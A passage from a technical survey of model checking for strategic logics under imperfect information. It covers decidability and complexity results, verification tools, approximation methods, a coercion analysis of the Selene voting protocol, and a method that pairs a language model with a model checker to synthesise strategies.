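One is to let the coalition act on its distributed knowledge, as *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) does. In the table above, no two places have the same pair of numbers, so allies who pool their signals always know where the opponent stopped, and their action at one cell no longer constrains their action at the next. More generally, the coalition behaves like a single player. To know what is possible now, this player needs only the set of states the play may be in, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. The algorithm builds a larger game from these sets. It also tracks which of the plays that look the same to the coalition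 have already reached the goal, since they may reach it at different times.

Dima and colleagues picture this player as a supervisor who collects the members' observations and tells each member only what to do. If the members shared their observations, they would keep the extra knowledge when they later joined other coalitions. *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* proves that model checking is undecidable when coalition members act only on their common knowledge, rather than on their distributed knowledge. Common knowledge depends on chains of links of any length, like the one that represents the tape.

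A second restriction is that the agents can be ordered so that each observes at least as much as the next. If ally 1 observes everything that ally 2 observes, then ally 2 confuses any two plays that ally 1 confuses, so the links can no longer alternate. Ally 1 knows everything that ally 2's actions depend on, so an algorithm can deal with the allies one at a time.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove a general theorem about such cases. Model checking all of ATL* is decidable for a class of models if an algorithm can decide whether a coalition has a joint strategy for a single goal, and if the class still contains a model when play starts from any later state. Here too the algorithm works through the formula from the inside out. The theorem covers agents whose order changes during play, and games in which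 the order lapses for a while. It relies on a definition in which an inner operator ignores how play reached the current state, so the man in the shooting gallery forgets where he saw the duck.

*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) shows that model checking is also decidable for Strategy Logic when the structure of the formula fits the order of the agents' observations. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium when the players' observations are ordered in this way.

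The third restriction is that everybody sees every action, as in many card games, where the deal is hidden but cards are played face up. The starting state and the actions determine the play, so an agent can be unsure only about the starting state. An algorithm can record where play would now be for each possible start and which starts each agent has ruled out, and there are finitely many such records. The games with public actions in the previous section are decidable for a similar reason.

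The fourth restriction is on how information enters the coalition. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, require that anything an outsider tells one member of a group A reaches every member. In the tape game the opponent's signals break this rule, because each reaches only one ally. Under the rule, if two plays begin in the same state, follow the same joint strategy for A and are joined by a chain of the members' links, no member can tell them apart. The coalition can therefore act as one player again, once the algorithm has dealt with each possible starting state. The result covers formulas whose coalitions lie within A.

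Belardinelli and colleagues apply it to terrorist fraud, in which an insider helps an attacker pass an identity check once without enabling him to pass it alone later. The formula needs one strategic operator inside another, because the coalition must succeed now and leave the attacker with no winning strategy afterwards. They analyse by hand a protocol that tests whether a card is physically close to its reader.

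One can also restrict the strategies instead of the models. Malvone describes natural strategies, ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". With recall, the conditions can describe patterns in the history. The operator bounds the list's length, so there are only finitely many lists to try. Model checking ATL with natural strategies is Δ₂ᵖ-complete without recall and PSPACE-complete with it, even under imperfect information. The formula then expresses that the coalition has a simple enough strategy, a reasonable question about human voters.

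### Models written as short descriptions

All these results are for explicit models. To study succinct ones, He and colleagues describe a model by Boolean variables, some private to an agent and others belonging to the environment, and by Boolean formulas for the starting states, the available actions and the next value of each variable. Each agent sees its own variables and some of the environment's. With n variables there may be 2ⁿ states, so a uniform strategy may be a table with exponentially many rows. The results need three more complexity classes:

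- **NEXP** consists of the problems for which an exponential-time algorithm can confirm every "yes" answer, given the right evidence. The evidence may be exponentially long.
- **P^NEXP** consists of the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a NEXP oracle. It corresponds to Δ₂ᵖ, with NEXP in place of NP.
- **AEXP(poly)** consists of the problems that one can settle by a debate. One side argues for "yes" and the other for "no", they take turns presenting evidence, which may be exponentially long, and an exponential-time algorithm picks the winner. The number of turns is polynomial.

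| Logic | Explicit model | Succinct model | Do the succinct results rule out a polynomial algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, objective ability | P | PSPACE-complete | not known |
| Coalition Logic, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete | yes |
| ATL with perfect information | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| ATL_ir, either kind of ability | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | P^NEXP-complete | yes |
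| ATL* with uniform memoryless strategies, either kind of ability | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete | yes |
| SLK | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete | yes |

NEXP, P^NEXP and AEXP(poly) all contain EXPTIME, so a problem that is complete for any of them has no polynomial algorithm, even if P equals NP. The succinct result for objective ability in Coalition Logic rules out a polynomial algorithm only if PSPACE differs from P, which nobody has proved.

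ATL* is harder than ATL_ir on explicit models, unless PSPACE equals Δ₂ᵖ, but equally hard on succinct ones. The extra difficulty of ATL* comes from long goals, which take time exponential in their length to check, and an algorithm for succinct models needs exponential time anyway. For both logics, the algorithm writes out the explicit model and then evaluates the formula from the inside out. The questions about different states do not depend on each other, so the algorithm can put exponentially many of them to an NP oracle at once. It needs only about as many rounds of queries as the formula has strategic operators, and He and colleagues use this to place the problem in P^NEXP.

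SLK may be harder still because its formulas can alternate between "there is" and "for every" strategy. The lower bound holds even without knowledge operators. In SLK every agent follows a uniform memoryless strategy, whereas in ATL_ir the agents outside the coalition can do anything. A memoryless outsider that waits once in a state must always wait there, which makes it easier to defeat. To compare the two logics, He and colleagues had to extend SLK to SLK_p, whose formulas can leave some agents without a strategy. SLK_p has the same complexity as SLK in both columns.

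### A correction

Huang, Chen and Su claimed in 2015 that succinct model checking for ATL_ir and its ATL* version, with objective ability, is NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. The hardness proof used a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X f, which concerns only one step and is therefore only PSPACE-complete to check. The membership proof described an exponential-time computation with polynomially many alternations, which shows the problem is in AEXP(poly) but not that it is in NEXP.

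The earlier claim of NEXP-completeness is also doubtful because an algorithm that checks a formula can check its negation by reversing the answer. NEXP-completeness would therefore imply that NEXP = coNEXP, which nobody has proved. The corrected class, P^NEXP, is closed under complement, as is Δ₂ᵖ, the corresponding class for explicit models.

### One step can be as hard as many

Checking objective ability is much easier for one step than for many, because only the joint action in the actual state matters. Subjective ability requires a choice in every state that some member considers possible, and a succinct model may have exponentially many such states.

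One example is a colouring game on a network of points, some of them joined by lines. Each starting state is a pair of points that are either identical or joined. Agent 2 sees the first point and agent 3 sees the second, and each names one of three colours. Agent 1 sees neither point and does nothing. The three agents win if the colours match when the points are identical and differ when the points are joined. Since agent 1 considers every pair possible, a joint strategy must win on all of them. Such a strategy exists exactly when one can colour the network with three colours so that joined points always differ.

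Deciding whether a network has such a colouring is NP-complete, so ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X win is NP-hard to check on explicit models under subjective ability. The third agent matters, since one-step abilities of coalitions with at most two members are easy to check, even inside fixpoint formulas, as Jamroga and colleagues report. If short Boolean formulas describe a network with exponentially many points, the colouring problem is NEXP-complete.

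He and colleagues prove the full result with agents that choose the values of Boolean functions instead of colours. An agent that sees only some of the variables must make the same choice whenever those variables have the same values, so its strategy is a function of them. Nested operators, with negations as in the formula φ_(k+1) above, raise the hardness from NEXP to P^NEXP. On succinct models, deciding whether a coalition knows what to do in the next step can therefore be as hard as deciding what it can achieve over any number of steps.

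## Model checkers and what has been verified with them

Model checking can give useful answers on particular models despite its worst-case complexity, and several research groups have built model checkers for strategic ability. MCMAS reads a text file that lists each agent's local states, the actions available in each, and how the agent's state changes. It stores sets of states as Boolean formulas instead of listing them. Its developers concentrated on strategies with perfect information, but an option restricts the strategies it considers to uniform ones. MCMAS-SLK extends it to Strategy Logic. STV, a tool for uniform strategies, reads templates from which it can generate any number of similar agents, such as ten voters. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a version of STV that shrinks models.

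| Tool | Logic | Strategies | Knowledge operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | ATL | with perfect information, or uniform and memoryless | yes |
| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic | uniform and memoryless | yes |
| STV | ATL and parts of ATL* | uniform and memoryless | yes |
| STV+KH | ATLH | uniform and memoryless | through the uncertainty operator |
| PSTV | ATLH with probabilities | uniform and memoryless | through the uncertainty operator |

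STV+KH and PSTV handle quantitative uncertainty. In tools that use memoryless strategies, the modeller can give agents memory only by writing it into their local states, which makes the model larger.

### Bounds that are easy to compute

Searching through uniform strategies is slow, but checking two easier formulas may make the search unnecessary. The upper bound is true whenever the original formula is true, so if the upper bound is false, the original is false. The lower bound is true only if the original is true. If the two bounds have the same truth value, the original has that value too.

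In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga and colleagues construct both bounds for ATL_ir with subjective ability. The upper bound asks whether every member of the coalition knows that the coalition could succeed if it saw everything. The lower bound is harder to find, because the usual fixpoint method may combine actions that do not fit into one uniform strategy. For one agent a and the goal F φ, the corrected method works as follows:

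1. Start with the states in which a knows φ.
2. Take a whole group of states that look the same to a. If there is one action that, repeated for as long as play stays in the group, leads from every state of the group into the set, add the whole group.
3. Repeat until no group can be added.

Each group receives its action only once, when it enters the set, so the actions always form a uniform strategy. For a coalition, the groups are larger and contain all states connected by chains of the members' links, as for common knowledge. With one agent, computing either bound takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

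Four earlier examples show how the bounds can turn out.

| Claim | Lower bound | Upper bound | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coercer can make sure that the voter votes for candidate 1 or gets punished. | true | true | true |
| The voter can avoid both. | false | false | false |
| Bob can open the safe, before the guard sets the code. | false | true | false |
| The man in the corridor with two doors can open the safe. | false | true | true |

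The coercer succeeds with the strategy "punish unless she proves that she voted for 1", and he can tell in each situation that it works. The voter would fail even if she saw everything. The upper bound for Bob ignores that he cannot see the code, so the bounds do not settle whether he has a strategy. They do not settle this for the man in the corridor either, although he does have one.

As in the corridor, the lower bound misses an ability if every winning strategy passes through a state where the agent, having forgotten how it got there, could no longer find a winning strategy. Jamroga and colleagues note that this happens in TianJi and Castles, two games that researchers had commonly used to test such tools. The players in these games do not remember their own recent moves, so the bounds do not help. Jamroga and colleagues argue that such forgetful players are unrealistic, which is fair,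 although recording their moves would make the models larger.

They then compared the bounds with exact checking by MCMAS, with a limit of 48 hours per problem. The first game was the referendum with proof and punishment, for several voters. The second was the end of a bridge hand, in which the declarer sees her own and her partner's cards and wants to win more than half of the remaining tricks. In a variant, she is absent-minded and does not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick. The bridge figures are averages over 20 random deals, except for the MCMAS time, which comes from a single deal.

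| Game | States | Time for both bounds | Time for MCMAS | Bounds agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coercion, 2 voters | 225 | under 0.01 s | 15 s | yes |
| coercion, 4 voters | 50,625 | 24 s | no answer | yes |
| bridge, 2 cards each | 310 | under 0.01 s | 2.4 hours | in all deals |
| bridge, 4 cards each | 534,722 | 175 s | no answer | in all deals |
| absent-minded bridge, 3 cards each | 51,865 | 32 s | no answer | in 80% of deals |

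The coercion rows are about whether the coercer has a strategy, and he does. The voter has no strategy to escape, and MCMAS needed only 0.12 seconds to check this with four voters. So the bounds saved time mainly where a strategy existed and MCMAS had to find it.

The perfect agreement in ordinary bridge also shows that these deals were easy in one respect. Whenever the declarer could have won against every possible distribution of the hidden cards by seeing them, she also had a single strategy that won against all of them. Jamroga and colleagues found by hand that the bounds diverge in decks of more than 20 cards, and a real deck has 52. None of the goals in these experiments concerned knowledge, and the agents' information limited only the strategies they could use.

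### True, false or unknown

An algorithm can also work on a smaller, abstract model that merges many states into one. Suppose 101 people vote on a proposal, and each has voted for it, voted against it or not yet voted. The full model has about 10⁴⁸ states. An abstract model that records only one voter's choice has three states. Each of them merges states where the proposal has a majority with states where it does not, so the fact "majority" has the value "unknown".

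To check a formula on a model with merged states, one can run an ordinary model checker twice. The pessimistic run counts unknown facts against the formula. It lets the coalition use an action only if it is available in all the merged states, while the opponents may use any action available in at least one. The optimistic run counts unknown facts in the formula's favour and reverses the rules for actions. If the two runs agree, their answer also holds in the full model.

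| Question | Pessimistic run | Optimistic run | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the voter vote for the proposal? | yes | yes | true |
| Can the others make her vote for it? | no | no | false |
| Can she make sure that it gets a majority? | no | yes | unknown |

The correct answer to the last question is no, because the other hundred may all vote against the proposal. An abstract model that also counts how many of them have voted for it has 303 states and is detailed enough to show this. Choosing which details to keep takes skill, because an abstraction that is too coarse leaves the answer unknown and one that is too fine makes the model too large again.

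Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, generalise this method from three truth values to any finite set of a suitable kind. The extra values can represent degrees, such as how polluted an area is, or conflicting reports from several databases. While a system is still running, a statement such as "the reactor eventually cools down" has the value "unknown" until the reactor cools down. Jamroga and colleagues prove that no single translation into ordinary ATL* works for every formula and every model, but a translation that depends on the model always works. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of truth values. The method also covers uniform strategies, but the logic has no knowledge operators.

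Three-valued model checking also helps with perfect recall, for which exact checking is undecidable under imperfect information. An earlier partial algorithm lets the agents remember only a limited stretch of the past. If they can achieve the goal with this limited memory, they can also achieve it with perfect recall. If not, the answer may remain unknown no matter how much of the past the algorithm lets them remember.

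### Checking a system in parts

Another way to avoid a huge model is never to put the whole system together. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the modeller writes down an assumption about how the rest of the system behaves and then checks two things separately. Suppose a voter needs a receipt from the election authority:

1. Against a small stand-in for the authority, which is only assumed to answer every request, can the voter make sure that she gets a receipt?
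2. Does the real authority, checked by itself, answer every request?

If both checks succeed, the voter has this ability in the real system. If the voter and the authority have a thousand local states each, the combined model may have a million states, while each check involves only a few thousand. The modeller has to find a good assumption. If it is too weak, the first check fails, but this does not show that the voter lacks the ability.

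Goals about knowledge need care here because the stand-in usually allows more behaviour than the real component, which adds states that an agent considers possible. If an agent knows a plain fact despite these extra states, it also knows that fact in the real system, but an agent that doesn't know a fact when the stand-in is used may know it in the real system. Suppose two people vote and officials publish a result of one to one. If the stand-in for the second voter may vote either way, the coercer cannot tell who voted for the proposal. But if the real second voter is a program that always votes for it, he can work out that the first voted against. A check of secrecy therefore needs an assumption that lets the coercer rule out exactly the same possibilities as the real components do.

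### The Selene voting protocol

The largest case study with an epistemic goal concerns Selene, an electronic voting protocol. *Verification of Multi-Agent Properties in Electronic Voting* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) models the protocol and checks whether a coercer can find out how somebody voted. In Selene, the authority publishes every vote in plain text next to a tracker, a label that belongs to one voter. Each voter receives the information that reveals her own tracker only after the votes are published, and can then check that the authority recorded her vote correctly. A voter under pressure can instead ask for false information that leads to a tracker next to a vote of the kind the coercer demanded, and show him that tracker.

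The model has an election authority, a coercer, one voter whom he threatens, and other voters. They act one at a time, in any order, except in joint events such as the coercer's demand. The threatened voter can revote several times, a common defence against pressure from relatives at home. The model leaves out the cryptography, so the results concern who learns what from the messages, not whether anybody can break the encryption.

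The property, for a candidate i and a number k, is:

```
<<c>>G ( (end and revote = k and voted = i)  →  K_c (voted = i) )
```

The property holds if the coercer has a uniform memoryless strategy under which, whenever the election ends after k rounds of revoting and the voter's final vote is for i, he knows that her final vote is for i. A true result is therefore bad for the voter. Kurpiewski and colleagues describe k as the number of revoting rounds that the coercer can observe. The property was true when k equalled the number of rounds in the model and false when k was one less, for both the first and the last of three candidates. On their reading of k, revoting protects the voter if the coercer misses a round, though he may still learn her vote by luck.

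The table gives the results for the first candidate and three rounds. "Search" tries uniform strategies directly. It picks an action for a group of indistinguishable states, follows all the consequences, and goes back to change the action if it fails on another branch. "Bounds" is the fixpoint method. The times exclude building the model.

| Agents | States | Transitions | True property: search / bounds | False property: search / bounds |
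|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36,300 | 74,600 | 0.003 s / 1.1 s | 0.3 s / 1.1 s |
| 5 | 1.55 million | 5.91 million | 0.16 s / 15 s | 2.1 s / 1.0 s |
| 6 | 76.1 million | 498 million | 0.5 s / 41 s | 5.2 s / 1.9 s |
| 7 | no model after 20 hours | | | |

On a server with 96 processors and almost a terabyte of memory, the tool could not finish listing the states for seven agents, only five of them voters, so it never began checking strategies. Storing parts of the model in a database saved memory but made the computation about ten times slower, so the team abandoned the idea. An algorithm that skips strategies when another is at least as good was slower than plain search, because this model had no strategies it could skip.

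Partial-order reduction helped somewhat, cutting the six-agent model by about 30% to 53.4 million states. If two voters fill in their ballots independently, the order does not matter, so the algorithm can generate one order and skip the other. It does this while building the model, so it never generates the skipped states.

Removing states is risky when the goal concerns knowledge, because an agent with fewer possibilities to consider may seem to know more. Kurpiewski and colleagues prove that the reduction is safe if it never skips an event involving an agent named in the formula. The proof covers formulas with no X, no nested strategic operators, and no temporal or strategic operators inside a knowledge operator. The coercer's property satisfies all three conditions.

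Since listing the states was the bottleneck, they can instead be generated only when the search for a strategy reaches them. *Towards Practical, On-the-Fly Verification of Strategic Ability for Knowledge and Information Flow*, the 2025 paper with the goal about two facts, takes this approach. Adding probabilities reduces the size of the models that can be checked. In the vVote experiments, for example, PSTV could not handle three voters.

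### Strategies that a person could follow

The strategies that these tools search for are tables with an entry for every situation, which no voter could memorise. With a natural strategy, the agent only needs to follow the first rule on its list whose condition is true. The coercer's winning strategy in the referendum has two rules:

1. If she has proved that she voted for candidate 1, let her go.
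2. Otherwise, punish her.

The size of a strategy is roughly the number of symbols in its conditions, so this one has size 2. The logic NatATL replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤ᵏ, which means A has a joint natural strategy of total size at most k. According to Kurpiewski and colleagues, researchers in an earlier study of the voting system Prêt à Voter wrote natural strategies by hand instead of having a tool find them.

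*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find strategies for NatATL. For a fixed limit k on strategy complexity, checking NatATL without memory takes polynomial time, but existing tools list every candidate strategy, and the number of candidates grows very fast with k. The standard upper bound is (p + b)^(k²) × mᵏ for p basic facts, b logical connectives and m actions. With five facts, three connectives, three actions and k = 5, that is about 10²⁵. Checking a single candidate is easy, as it is for a strategy table.

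The method therefore divides the work:

1. The language model Qwen3-32B receives the game, the coalition, the goal and the bound k, and proposes a strategy.
2. A program checks that the proposal is a well-formed list of rules.
3. The model checker VITAMIN tests whether the strategy achieves the goal against everything the other agents can do.
4. If the test fails, its result guides a new proposal.

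To test the method, Aruta and colleagues built a collection of 4,211 problems. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggested settings such as access control and traffic management, and five experts chose among them and wrote the first problems by hand. A program then produced variants, for instance by renaming the agents, lowering k or redirecting a transition. The development and test data never shared variants of the same problem, so a high score could not come from recognising a renamed problem. Some problems have no solution, to test whether the method proposes strategies where none exist.

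The method reached the right outcome in 92% of cases. It handled games with up to 50 states, coalitions of up to 11 agents and values of k up to 100. Every strategy it accepts is correct, because VITAMIN has checked it. But it can miss a strategy that exists, so it cannot establish that a coercer is unable to do something. The games are small partly because each must fit into the language model's input. The Selene model, by contrast, has 76 million states, which makes it hard to handle even before any strategy is considered.

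The goals in this collection concern events, not knowledge. The agents' information does not limit their strategies either, because the games have no indistinguishability relations and a rule may test any basic fact about the current state. Bob could therefore follow a rule to type 0 if the code is 0. To prevent this, the modeller could let each agent's rules test only facts the agent can observe. Every natural strategy would then be uniform, and the checking step would stay the same.
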